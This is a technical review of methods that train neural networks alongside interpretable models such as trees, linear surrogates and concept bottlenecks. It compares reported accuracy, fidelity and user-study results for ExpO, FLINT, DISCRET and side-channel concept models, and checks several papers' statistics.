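The molecular test covered 7,831 molecules and 12 kinds of toxicity. The predictor was a graph neural network, which takes a molecule's atoms and bonds as input. The witnesses were decision trees that branch on whether a molecule contains particular substructures. The two models therefore use different descriptions of the same molecule, so matching outputs don't mean that the network's calculation resembles the tree's.

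The network's AUC was 0.826 with the symmetric game and 0.815 without the regulariser. A version with a hard limit on disagreement in every neighbourhood scored 0.744. The paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so the gain of 0.011 could be chance, but the loss of 0.071 under the hard limit is much larger.

To measure fidelity, Lee and colleagues took pairs of molecules that the network scored differently and counted how often the trees put them in the same order. Regularisation raised this share from 0.735 to 0.759 within neighbourhoods, and from 0.922 to 0.967 across the whole test set, with each molecule scored by its own tree. When they cut the maximum depth by three questions, the regularised network's trees still reached 0.958 across the test set, compared with 0.922 for the unregularised network's full-depth trees.

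The penalty did not affect every molecule, though, because about 40% had neighbourhoods of at most two molecules, where a tree with one question can normally match any network. Among the rest, the median neighbourhood had 59 molecules, and the full-depth tree for a neighbourhood that size could have five levels of questions and 32 possible answers.

The witness trees also predicted toxicity well, with an AUC of 0.824, while a single decision tree trained on the outcomes scored 0.617. This doesn't show that a small tree can replace the network, because each molecule has its own witness, and fitting it requires the network's predictions for the neighbouring molecules.

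#### Machine vibrations

The second test gives a clearer picture of the cost, because it covers a range of weights. The network forecast the next 20 readings from sensors on machine bearings, using the previous 80. Each witness was a linear formula based on the last two readings, fitted to a window extending nine time steps in each direction. These are the results for the asymmetric game, in hundredths:

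| Regularisation weight | Forecast error | Disagreement with witness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.14 | 4.20 |
| 0.1 | 8.06 | 4.18 |
| Higher | 8.31 | 3.43 |
| Higher still | 9.28 | 1.13 |
| Second highest | 9.79 | 0.19 |
| Highest | 9.83 | 0.00 |

At a weight of 0.1, forecasts improved by about 1%, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the general benefit of regularisation. But disagreement fell by less than 1%, so the network was hardly easier to explain. Removing 73% of the disagreement raised forecast error by 14%, and removing all of it raised error by 21%.

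At the highest penalty weight, the witnesses' coefficients also stopped changing over time. The penalty applied only within short windows, but the network ended up following one linear rule along the whole sequence. Lee and colleagues warn that strict local linearity implies global linearity. Neighbouring windows overlap, so if a straight line fits each window exactly, the lines must usually be the same.

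### Fitting a line around each example

ExpO applies a similar idea to tabular data. Plumb and colleagues fit a linear model to *f*'s outputs on randomly altered copies of each training example, and the penalty is that model's average squared error.

For example, suppose *f* predicts a risk of 20% for a patient aged 60, and 50% for otherwise identical patients aged 70 and 80. The best-fitting straight line gives 25%, 40% and 55%. The errors are 5, 10 and 5 percentage points, so the penalty is 0.005. Training would push the middle prediction down and the outer two up. If *f* had predicted 20%, 50% and 80%, the risk would rise more steeply but the penalty would be zero, because the ExpO penalty measures only how far the predictions depart from a straight line.

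A linear model can match *f* exactly if there are too few neighbours. The song data has 90 features, so training requires running *f* at least 90 extra times for every example, as well as fitting the linear model. The faster version, which varies one feature at a time, needs far fewer neighbours. Every model in these experiments still trained within a few minutes.

#### Explanation and prediction errors

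Plumb and colleagues tested the trained networks with LIME and with MAPLE, a tool that learns from the data which examples count as neighbours. Both tools differ from the linear fit used in training, so an improvement here is better evidence than a lower training penalty. The table shows test results averaged over 20 trials. Explanation error is the mean squared gap between *f* and LIME's linear model at nearby points.

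| Data set | Prediction error: normal → ExpO | Explanation error: normal → ExpO | Reduction in explanation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.041 → 0.011 | 73% |
| Communities | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 | 28% |
| Day | 0.001 → 0.000002 | 0.0012 → 0.00004 | 97% |
| Housing | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 | 59% |
| Music | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.112 → 0.066 | 41% |
| Red wine | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.0025 | 92% |
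| Songs | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 | 75% |

Plumb and colleagues claim that fidelity improved by at least 25%. That holds for every row above, but some of their other measures improved slightly less. With MAPLE, for instance, the reductions on the communities and music data were between 18% and 23%.

The evidence for better accuracy is weaker. The paper reports lower prediction error on the communities, day and song data. If the spreads in its table are standard errors, as the caption states, only the gain on the day data is clearly larger than the noise. The gain on the song data is 0.026 and its standard error would be about 0.024, yet the paper marks this gain as statistically significant. That would make sense if the spreads are actually standard deviations over the 20 trials. In that case the song gain is clearly significant and the communities gain probably is too, although rounding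 makes it close. The changes on the other four data sets are too small to be significant under either interpretation.

An ordinary L1 penalty did about as well as ExpO on accuracy. It reduced the prediction error to 0.46 on the communities data and 0.68 on the music data, and nearly eliminated it on the day data. But it barely changed the explanation errors except on the day data, which is almost linear. The improvement in fidelity is therefore specific to ExpO, while the accuracy gains probably aren't.

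On a hospital data set, *f* predicted deaths with 83.4% accuracy when trained with ExpO and 83.0% without it, and ExpO cut LIME's explanation error by more than 70%. The faster version of ExpO also improved the explanations, but accuracy dropped to 82.0%.

The penalty acts only around training examples, so it does not guarantee better explanations of new inputs. In an earlier workshop paper, Plumb and colleagues bound how much worse the explanations can be on unseen inputs, and link this bound to how much *f* varies within a neighbourhood.

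ExpO also changes the model itself, so the clearer explanation describes a different model from the one ordinary training would have produced. In the housing examples, the regularised network relied more on one neighbourhood statistic and less on distance, road access and tax.

#### Comparison with self-explaining networks

A self-explaining neural network (SENN) produces linear weights for each input and uses them to make its prediction. Plumb and colleagues compared it with ExpO on a breast-cancer data set. When they tuned ExpO for accuracy, it was significantly more accurate than SENN but harder to explain, with a LIME error of 0.1 compared with 0.013. When they raised ExpO's regularisation weight until its accuracy fell to about SENN's level, its LIME error dropped to 0.0035, roughly a quarter of SENN's.

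Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that this is an unusual comparison, because SENN is designed to supply its own explanations. Those explanations had an error of only 0.000031, more than 100 times lower than LIME's error on the heavily regularised ExpO network, but they changed almost 90 times as much between nearby inputs. Plumb and colleagues call the two sets of results generally comparable, but both differences are large, and one favours SENN while the other favours ExpO. The experiment supports ExpO for people who want to use LIME or MAPLE, but it doesn't establish that ExpO's explanations are better than SENN's own.

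#### The user study

Plumb and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They recruited 60 participants online and gave them two housing-price models, one trained normally and one with ExpO. Participants had to raise each model's predicted price into a target range by changing one feature at a time. After every change, they saw the new prediction and a new explanation. The researchers hid the features' names so that participants could not rely on their knowledge of house prices.

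Six participants were excluded because their extreme numbers of steps suggested random clicking. The remaining 54 took an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the normal one (p = 0.001). When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO's, 11 chose the normal model's and 15 had no preference. When asked which model behaved more as they expected, 26 chose the ExpO model, 11 chose the normal one and 17 had no preference.

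This is stronger evidence than a rating of how convincing an explanation looks. Participants changed the inputs and saw whether *f* responded as the explanation predicted, and they had no feature names to make a wrong explanation seem plausible. But the two conditions differed in the model as well as the explanation. A smoother model may be easier to steer even with a poor explanation, which could account for some of the 30% reduction in steps. Most of the participants who preferred the normal model said they could reach the target faster with it. Plumb and colleagues suspect these participants benefited from its poorly explained predictions, which can jump unexpectedly into the target range.

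### Why the reported costs differ

Much of the difference comes from how many inputs one simple model must describe. Suppose an outcome is the square of a single normally distributed feature with a standard deviation of 1. The best straight line for all the data has a mean squared error of 2. A line fitted only to neighbours of one input, generated with a standard deviation of 0.5 as in ExpO's training, has an error of 0.125. With the standard deviation of 0.1 that Plumb and colleagues used for testing, the error is 0.0002. An accurate *f* can therefore follow the curve closely and still have a good linear explanation around each input. A global tree with two or three questions has to approximate the whole curve in a few flat steps, so a strong penalty removes much of the detail that made *f* accurate.

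Local explanations cover less than a single tree that describes the whole model. A hospital can inspect that tree before using the model, but it would need 500 local explanations for 500 patients. Regional trees are a compromise in which a handful of trees each cover a group of patients that doctors already recognise.

The way the weight was chosen also favours ExpO. Plumb and colleagues tried six weights and chose the one with the best validation loss for each data set. The largest gave the penalty a tenth of the task loss's initial influence. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it tends to rule out weights that noticeably reduce accuracy. Wu and colleagues included very strong penalties to show the whole trade-off. When Plumb and colleagues raised ExpO's weight in the breast-cancer test, its accuracy fell too. The bearing forecasts also got worse under a local penalty once agreement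 rose substantially.

A network that is easy for one kind of *g* to describe may be hard for another. Plumb and colleagues found that LIME explains even small decision trees poorly. A tree's prediction jumps at each cut-off, and a straight line cannot follow the jump. Training a network to resemble a short tree could therefore make LIME's explanations of it worse, so the designer has to choose the form of explanation before training.

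## What happens when a black box and an interpretable branch are trained together?

Tree regularisation and ExpO change only the black box *f*, and the tree or linear model that describes it is fitted separately. Joint training updates both *f* and the interpretable branch *g*, and keeps both. How much accuracy *f* loses then depends on how closely *g* can match its predictions. A branch that uses the network's hidden layers can match it more closely than a linear model of the raw inputs can, but is harder to understand.

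### An interpreter built on hidden layers

FLINT (Framework to Learn with Interpretation), by Parekh and colleagues, attaches an interpreter *g* to an ordinary image classifier *f*. The interpreter passes the output of one or two of *f*'s later layers through a small network of about three layers, which produces 24 to 36 non-negative numbers called attributes. *g* then computes a weighted sum of the attributes for each class and converts the sums into probabilities.

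If *g* classifies a sketch as a dog, the explanation lists the attributes that contributed most to the dog total. To find out what an attribute stands for, a user looks at the images that activate it most strongly, along with computer-generated versions that exaggerate the pattern. One attribute responds to the ears and mouths of dogs and to the manes of lions.

Training minimises *f*'s task loss plus three other terms. The faithfulness regulariser is a cross-entropy between the two models' predictions. As written in the paper, for a fixed *f* this loss is lowest when *g* assigns all its probability to *f*'s most probable class. If *f* gives "dog" 70% and "lion" 30%, the loss is 0.61 when *g* gives the same probabilities and 0.36 when *g* gives "dog" 100%. The term therefore trains *g* to predict the same class as *f*, but not to reproduce *f*'s uncertainty.

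Another term makes the attributes retain information about the image by penalising the error when a decoder network reconstructs the image from them. When Parekh and colleagues left this term out, most attributes no longer matched any consistent visual pattern. The last term favours explanations with few active attributes for each image, but different ones across images.

These extra terms matter because *g* can easily match *f* by making each attribute a copy of one class score, so that it predicts "dog" because the dog attribute is active. The two models would agree almost perfectly, but the explanation would be worthless. Parekh and colleagues saw this happen when they gave the regulariser a high weight and when they connected *g* to the last convolutional block of their larger network. They lowered the weight to 0.1 for the sketches to avoid it.

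#### Accuracy and agreement

The table shows percentages averaged over four runs. The plain network has the same architecture as *f* but was trained only on the task loss. In the last column, *g* was trained to explain this plain network, whose parameters stayed frozen.

| Data set | Plain network's accuracy | *f*'s accuracy | *g*'s accuracy | Agreement, joint training | Agreement, frozen network |
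|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 90.4 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 84.7 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 93.2 | 89.1 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

Joint training barely changed *f*'s accuracy, which stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the plain network's. *g* was noticeably less accurate only on the clothes, by 3.6 points. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the same interpreter trained directly on the true labels, so we can't tell how much accuracy *g* lost by being trained to match *f*.

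More surprisingly, joint training did little to improve agreement. It made almost no difference on the digits and sketches, and agreement was slightly lower on the clothes. Only the photographs showed a clear gain, of 4.1 points, but the researchers also halved the regulariser's weight for the frozen network in that comparison, so joint training may not account for all of the gain. Most of FLINT's fidelity seems to come from giving *g* access to *f*'s hidden layers, which doesn't require changing *f*.

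The models disagree more on harder tasks. In single runs, agreement was 85.2% on CIFAR100, which has 100 image classes, and 80.0% on a dataset of 200 bird species. *f*'s accuracy again stayed within 0.3 points of the plain network's. For about 97% of the images in both datasets, *f*'s prediction was among *g*'s top five.

Parekh and colleagues also looked at the sketches on which the models disagreed. For 141 of them, or 0.7% of the test set, *f* was right but its answer wasn't among *g*'s top three. Only three of these were apples, and none looked much like an apple. Parekh and colleagues suggest that disagreement could warn that a prediction is unreliable. But *f* was correct on these sketches, so the warning would be about the explanation.

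Agreement depends heavily on the number of attributes. On the sketches, it was 19.5% with four attributes, 57.6% with eight and 90.8% with 24. With too few attributes, each also has to represent patterns from many classes, which makes it harder to interpret. The regulariser's start time mattered much less. On the photographs, agreement stayed at about 93% to 94% when the regulariser started between the third and tenth of 25 passes through the data, but fell to 86.3% when it started at pass 24.

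### A linear model of the raw inputs

In *Exploring Multi-Task Learning for Explainability*, Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos trained a neural network together with a linear model. The two share no layers, so that the linear model stays transparent. Its coefficients apply directly to inputs such as age or income and are the same for everyone.

The loss is a weighted average of the network's task loss and the squared difference between the two models' predictions. The linear model has no task loss of its own. The researchers varied the task loss's weight from 10% to 90%. The table shows the results at 10%, which puts the most weight on agreement. Error and disagreement are mean squared differences, averaged over five runs.

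| Data set | Network alone | Network, joint training | Linear model alone | Disagreement: separate → joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (accuracy) | 85.0% | 83.6% | 82.4% | 0.033 → 0.001 |
| Titanic survival (accuracy) | 78.5% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 0.048 → 0.001 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.541 | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.034 → 0.001 |
| Car fuel economy (error) | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.176 | 0.093 → 0.001 |
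| California housing (error) | 0.237 | 0.403 | 0.410 | 0.199 → 0.0006 |

Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos describe the loss of predictive performance at low shares as small. That is reasonable for income and wine, but the housing error rose by 70%, to almost the same level as the linear model's. On the Titanic data, the network did worse than the linear model. There is little reason to keep the network at this setting.

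The housing results closely follow the formula from the drug example. Let R be the gap between the linear model's error and the network's, 0.410 − 0.237 = 0.173. The regression task loss is close to half the squared error when errors are small, so a 10% share corresponds to λ = 18. The formula then predicts an error of 0.39 and a disagreement of 0.0005, compared with the observed 0.403 and 0.0006. With equal shares, λ is 2, and the formula predicts 0.31 and 0.019, compared with the observed 0.307 and 0.025. As in the drug example, the models agree because training removes from the network whatever the linear model can't express.

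Putting less weight on agreement gave better results on the income and housing data. With a 70% share for the task loss, the network's accuracy on the income data was still 85.0%, and disagreement fell from 0.033 to 0.018. With an 80% share on the housing data, disagreement halved and the error fell slightly, to 0.221. On the wine data, however, at shares of 70% and above, the jointly trained linear model matched its network less well than a separately fitted surrogate matched the plain network. Refitting the linear model at the end of training would show whether the network had become harder to describe or the linear model was not fully fitted to it.

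The researchers also checked whether LIME could explain the jointly trained networks better. Results from a single run were mixed. On the housing data, LIME's error fell at every setting, from 1.26 to between 0.003 and 0.94, but on the Titanic data it rose at four of the nine settings. Unlike ExpO, this loss doesn't directly reward explanations that are accurate near each input.

#### Fixing the linear model first

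Acun and Nasraoui's *In-Training Explainability Frameworks* compares two ways of training a black box *f* with an interpretable model *g*. In "pre-hoc" training, *g* is held fixed while it guides the training of *f*. In "co-hoc" training, the two are trained jointly, and *g* also has its own task loss. In both, *g* is a sparse logistic regression and *f* is a factorisation machine, which can represent interactions between pairs of features.

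They tested both versions on two sets of film ratings and on 10,459 applications for home-equity credit. They measured fidelity with an AUC between the two models' outputs, so a score of 0.92 doesn't mean that the models agree on 92% of cases.

With λ chosen on validation data, joint training raised fidelity from 0.829 to 0.919 on the smaller film dataset, from 0.888 to 0.948 on the larger one, and from 0.773 to 0.857 on the credit data. *f*'s task AUC changed by at most 0.005. Fixing *g* first gave similar accuracy, but fidelity was about 0.01 lower than with joint training.

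The black box had little accuracy to lose, though, because its AUC was only 0.009 to 0.020 higher than the logistic regression's. On the larger film set, it lost most of that advantage at λ = 1. Its AUC fell from 0.808 to 0.790 in the guided version and 0.792 in the joint version, while the logistic regression scored 0.788. At λ = 0.25, joint training already raised fidelity to 0.912 with no loss of AUC. This fits the earlier derivation, in which the first gains in agreement reduce accuracy the least.

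The small gains in accuracy on the other two data sets are doubtful. On the credit data, the paper reports an AUC of 0.770 for the original black box and 0.774 after joint training. But at λ = 0.01, where the regulariser should have almost no effect, the AUC was 0.759, an unexplained drop more than twice as large as the claimed gain.

Acun and Nasraoui also say they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the loss, which compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two and has an upper limit, but the expanded formula in their paper leaves out that average. The printed formula is half the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which has no upper limit and would penalise a confident disagreement much more heavily. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which version the code uses.

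### Averaging the two predictions

DISCRET, Wu and colleagues' method for estimating treatment effects, generates a short rule for each person that the person satisfies. For a premature infant, the rule might specify a very low weight and a teenage mother with a history of drug use. DISCRET then finds all the infants in the training data who satisfy the rule, and estimates the effect of home visits as the average outcome of those who had visits minus the average outcome of those who didn't.

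Two infants with the same rule always get the same estimate, because the rule alone determines which training records the method uses. A database search has no useful gradient, so the researchers train the rule generator by reinforcement learning. The reward is higher when the retrieved records predict the observed outcome well.

To improve accuracy, Wu and colleagues add a black box that uses the same encoder as the rule generator, and take the weighted average (*f* + λ*g*)/(1 + λ) as the final prediction. They tried λ values of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10.

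Averaging the two predictions doesn't penalise the discrepancy between the black box and the rules, although the paper describes it that way. Once the two are combined, the rule generator's reward depends on how close the average is to the outcome. Suppose the outcome is 70, the black box predicts 60 and λ is 2. The best prediction for the rule is then 75, because (60 + 2 × 75)/3 = 70. The reward therefore pushes the rule's prediction past the correct answer and further from the black box's. A separate loss trains the black box to predict the outcome, so nothing in this scheme directly rewards agreement.

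The combination improved accuracy in some tests. On data based on cancer genomes, the test error in the average treatment effect fell 18%, from 0.067 to 0.055. On satellite images of Uganda, it fell from 1.707 to 1.662, but the rules alone had the same error, so the black box did not improve accuracy there.

On a version of the infant data with a continuous treatment, the black box had an error of 0.112, the rules 0.801, and the combination 0.102. Averaging the first two sets of predictions with λ at 2 or more could not have reduced the error below about 0.23, so either training them together changed their predictions considerably, or the search selected λ = 0, which leaves the rules out of the final prediction.

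Whatever the reason for the gains, the combined system loses the main benefit of the rules. Two infants covered by the same rule can now get different estimates, because the black box's output may differ between them.

### A linear model generated for each input

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, introduced the network that Hammer and colleagues later regularised. The network predicts with a new set of linear weights for each input, so the linear formula gives exactly the system's prediction for that input. Kadra and colleagues call this "free lunch" explainability because it needs no separate explanation method.

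A matching prediction doesn't mean that the weights show what would happen if a feature changed. Kadra and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with two interlocking half-moons, by applying each formula to points near the one it was generated for. The full system classified every point correctly, but a formula generated for one point classified 84% of points correctly in the smallest neighbourhood and 77% in the largest.

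Hammer and colleagues argue that the original system's L1 penalty makes misleading weights more likely. This penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, so it favours formulas that use few features. In their earlier example, with features of 2 and 4, the correct weights of 1 and 3 have a total size of 4. Weights of 0 and 3.5 also predict 14, but their total size is only 3.5, so the penalty prefers them even though they imply that the first feature has no effect. (It doesn't favour the paper's own wrong pair, 7 and 0, which has a total size of 7.)

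In general, the formula with the smallest total weight puts all of it on whichever feature has the largest value for that input. If every feature is close to zero, using the intercept, a constant that doesn't depend on any feature, takes even less weight. This explains the near-zero weights in their artificial test, where the unregularised system put nearly the whole prediction into the intercept.

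Hammer and colleagues call their remedy Local Fidelity Regularization. It tests the weights at new points created between an input and its neighbours in the training data. The researchers considered matching the weights to the system's exact gradient instead, but this would need more computation and could pick up tiny, noisy fluctuations.

For classification, the neighbours come from the same class as the original input, so the penalty mostly tests the weights in directions that don't change the outcome. Someone who has been refused credit would probably care more about directions that could reverse the decision.

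The table shows the AUC (also written AUROC) on seven public data sets, with a single logistic regression for comparison.

| Data set | Without the regulariser | With it | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.794 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Software defects | 0.749 | 0.783 | 0.782 |
| Blood donation | 0.693 | 0.717 | 0.734 |
| Credit card approval | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.915 |
| Christine | 0.787 | 0.752 | 0.787 |
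| Jasmine | 0.816 | 0.855 | 0.825 |
| Fabert | 0.895 | 0.905 | 0.913 |
| Average | 0.808 | 0.818 | 0.820 |

The regulariser improved the AUC on five of the seven data sets. The average gain was about 0.01, which is about one standard error given the variation between data sets. This is weak evidence of a real improvement, but it suggests that any loss of accuracy is usually small. The largest drop was on Christine, which has 1,636 features, and Hammer and colleagues report that a smaller regularisation weight would have done better there.

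A bigger problem for the method is that logistic regression (last column), which uses the same weights for every input, did slightly better on average than the regularised system. These data sets therefore don't show much need for a separate formula for each input.

The evidence for better explanations is stronger. On artificial data with sudden steps, the regulariser reduced the error when using the weights to predict local changes from 3.95 to 0.13. LIME's error was 3.20 when explaining an ordinary network. This measure closely resembles what the regulariser minimises, so some improvement was likely. But the weights' correlation with Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, also rose from 0.34 to 0.81. On smoother non-linear data, the error fell from 0.30 to 0.09, but the correlation stayed close to zero.

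### Who bears the cost, and do shared layers help?

When *g* is a linear model of the raw inputs, most of the loss in accuracy falls on *f*, because *g* cannot represent the patterns that make *f* more accurate. In FLINT, *f* loses almost no accuracy, but *g* is either less accurate or disagrees with *f*. The generated linear models have only one prediction, so any loss of accuracy affects every user. DISCRET's averaging protects accuracy, but users can no longer trace the final prediction to a rule.

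Shared hidden layers seem to help with agreement. When Parekh and colleagues connected *g* to a single layer of the sketch classifier, it agreed with *f* on 78.0% of predictions using the 9th convolutional layer, 85.6% using the 13th and 96.0% using the 16th. *f*'s accuracy was at least 85.2% each time. They also compared FLINT with VIBI, an explainer that has no access to hidden layers. On the frozen photograph classifier, agreement was 89.1% for FLINT and 64.2% for VIBI. The two explainers differ in other ways too, so a cleaner test would compare two versions of the same interpreter, one with access to the hidden layers and one with only the image.

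The drawback is that only the last step of *g* is simple. An explanation based on later layers of *f* leaves more of the calculation unexplained, because more of it happens before those layers. A person can see that attribute 5 added to the dog score, but has to work out from example images what attribute 5 is. In a survey of 20 people, most with advanced technical training, participants accepted the researchers' descriptions of the attributes in 77.5% of responses and rejected deliberately wrong ones in 83.7%. This suggests that people can understand the attributes, but it doesn't show that *f* uses them.

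Shared layers rule out some unfaithful explanations. If *f*'s early layers have discarded a feature of the image, *g* can't base its answer on that feature. However, *f* and *g* may still use different information from the layer they share. The reconstruction loss could encourage this, since it trains the shared layers to keep details that help reconstruct the image, whether or not *f* needs them to classify it. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee complete faithfulness, because the last parts of the two models differ.

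One of their experiments comes close to testing this. They shuffled the attribute values for each image, and *g*'s accuracy fell by 74 to 88 percentage points, to roughly the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. This shows that *g* depends on its attributes, but it can't show whether *f* relies on the same information, because *f* doesn't use the attributes to make its prediction. To find that out, researchers would need to alter the shared layer so that one attribute switches off, then check whether *f*'s prediction changes as *g*'s weights imply.

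## Can a concept-based model be made to rely on its concepts rather than an opaque bypass?

FLINT's classifier makes its predictions without using the attributes that explain them. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts from its explanation. Given a photograph of a bird, one network estimates human-named concepts, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized", and a label predictor then predicts the species from those concepts alone. The model learns each concept from labelled examples, so "black wings" should mean what a person would take it to mean. Users can also correct the concepts. If the model misses a bone spur in an X-ray, a radiologist can mark it as present and get a new diagnosis.

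### Why incomplete concepts cost accuracy

The label predictor can't use anything the concepts leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a model that must recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales. A set of concepts is complete if, once they are known, the image adds no information about the label. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real data sets rarely have a complete set, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need.

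Relying on concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracies on CUB, a standard set of bird photographs, of 91.9% for a black box and between 63.9% and 70.8% for four basic concept bottleneck models. Training the best of the four for ten times as long raised its accuracy to 79.5%, so incomplete concepts don't account for the whole gap.

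That model could also bypass its concepts, because it passed on probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and learned the concepts and the species together. A concept's probability can then carry extra information about the species, which researchers call leakage. For example, the model might put "black wings" at 91% for crows and 94% for ravens. Training the concept and species parts separately limits leakage, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the four.

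A side channel openly carries the extra information along a second path from the image to the label predictor, often as a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. These numbers can encode anything in the image, so the model can become about as accurate as a black box. But the task loss rewards a correct prediction whichever path it came from. In the extreme case, the side channel carries the answer and the label predictor copies it, so the model would still list accurate concepts for each bird, but none of them would affect the predicted species.

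### Running one model in two modes

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this problem by running the same model with and without its side channel. Let *x* be the image, *c* the concepts and *z* the content of the side channel. In the default mode, the model predicts as usual:

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*c* | *x*) p(*z* | *x*) p(*y* | *c*, *z*)

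The sum covers all possible values of *c* and *z*. The bottleneck mode replaces p(*z* | *x*) with p(*z*), which is the same for every image:

p(*ȳ* | *x*) = Σ p(*c* | *x*) p(*z*) p(*y* | *c*, *z*)

Two images with the same concepts now always get the same prediction. The default mode is the black box *f*, and the bottleneck mode is *g*. A person can follow *g* only if the label predictor is simple, such as a linear model or a set of rules. A designer can obtain p(*z*) by averaging the side channel over the training images or by having the model learn a constant during training.

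The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which both modes give the same answer. If the modes agree on 600 of 1,000 faces, the score is 60%. A high score means the model relies little on the side channel. Debot and Marra at one point describe the score as how often the prediction changes, but their formula counts agreement.

They use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate how far a score measured on *n* test cases may lie from the true one:

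P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05. With 1,000 cases, this gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. The interval around a score of 60% is therefore roughly 56% to 64%, not the 58% to 62% that Debot and Marra give. An interval of ±2 points would require about 4,600 cases.

SIS is a form of fidelity, but it is stronger evidence than agreement between a network and a separate tree, because the two modes it compares share their concepts and label predictor and differ only in the side channel. Comparing them therefore intervenes on a variable inside *f*.

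The score can still be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If the default mode predicts "yes" for 80% of faces, a bottleneck mode that always predicts "yes", regardless of the concepts, has an SIS of 80%. Like any measure of label agreement, SIS also doesn't capture changes in confidence.

#### The penalty

SIS regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the divergence between the default and bottleneck modes' predictions. Debot and Marra suggest total variation distance or symmetric KL divergence. The rest of the loss trains the concepts on their labels and the default mode on the task, and the bottleneck mode has no task loss of its own. The penalty falls if the label predictor gives the side channel less weight, or if the side channel's content varies less from image to image.

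The model can also reduce the penalty in an unwanted way, by moving the opaque information into the concepts. Debot and Marra guard against this by rounding each concept to yes or no and stopping the task gradient before it reaches the concept predictor.

### What the penalty changed

They tested the method on two data sets. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the models had to predict whether a person was labelled male, young or attractive from other attributes, such as blond hair or a beard. These concepts are incomplete, meaning they don't contain all the information the task needs. In MNIST-Addition, the models had to predict the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts are the digits themselves, which are enough to determine the sum.

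Without the penalty, the most accurate models had low scores on both data sets. The MNIST-Addition scores are more surprising, because a neural label predictor could have calculated the sum from the digits alone. With the penalty, models with neural predictors stayed accurate and hardly used the side channel. As with the Rashomon effect, several solutions were equally accurate, and the task loss did not favour the one based on concepts.

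However, the comparison probably makes the unregularised models look worse than they are. The regularised models learned their constant *z* during training, whereas for unregularised models with a numerical side channel, Debot and Marra used the average of the channel's values. The label predictor may never have seen an input like that average, which could explain some of the disagreement. A fairer baseline would keep the trained model fixed and search for the constant that gives the highest agreement.

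For a linear label predictor on CelebA, the penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75% in the most accurate regularised version. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unnamed side-channel neurons, whereas with it the largest belonged to concepts such as grey hair. Weights are an imperfect guide to influence, because a small weight on a neuron with large values can matter more than a large weight on a concept. Debot and Marra also chose the most accurate regularised version from a range of penalty strengths, which favours mild penalties, so the 0.19-point drop doesn't show how much accuracy would change if the side channel had no influence at all.

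The penalty also made the models gain more accuracy when their concepts were corrected. Debot and Marra tested this by replacing predicted concepts with their true values, one at a time in random order, and measuring accuracy after each step. The larger gain is useful evidence because the loss doesn't train for it directly.

#### Other ways to encourage concept use

Debot and Marra compared their penalty with dropout, which switches the side channel off for randomly chosen batches during training. Dropout raised SIS only up to the point where accuracy would begin to suffer. It trains the label predictor to work without the side channel, whereas penalising the difference between the modes also discourages the predictor from using the side channel when it is available.

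Debot and Marra based their dropout comparison on *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), whose own results look better. In its model, CREAM, the side channel for CelebA became constant, so it could not make one prediction differ from another. On pictures of clothes, the channel's output varied most for classes that the concepts could not separate, such as shirts and T-shirts, and little for trousers or bags. Debot and Marra tested a model with a different architecture, so their result may understate how well CREAM's approach works.

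### Why a linear predictor may still need the side channel

On MNIST-Addition, linear label predictors were either very accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or very inaccurate and independent of it. Missing information can't explain the low accuracy, because the two digits determine the sum.

Debot and Marra explain it with XOR, a task in which the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is true. This has the same structure as the earlier drug example. A linear predictor gives each patient the score *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *b*, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are 1 if the patient takes drug A or drug B, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The four scores are:

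| Drugs taken | Score | Required sign |
|---|---|---|
| A only | *w*₁ + *b* | Positive |
| B only | *w*₂ + *b* | Positive |
| Neither | *b* | Negative |
| Both | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* | Negative |

The top two scores add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, and so do the bottom two. Classifying all four groups correctly would require this total to be both positive and negative, so a linear predictor can be right about at most three of them.

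A side channel solves the problem by combining the concepts in advance. Suppose one neuron is 1 for "A but not B" and another is 1 for "B but not A". Adding them and subtracting 0.5 gives a score that always has the right sign. The side channel supplies no information beyond the two concepts, but the linear predictor gives the concepts themselves no weight, so the explanation is lost. If the four groups are equally common, replacing each neuron with its average of 0.25 gives everyone a score of zero.

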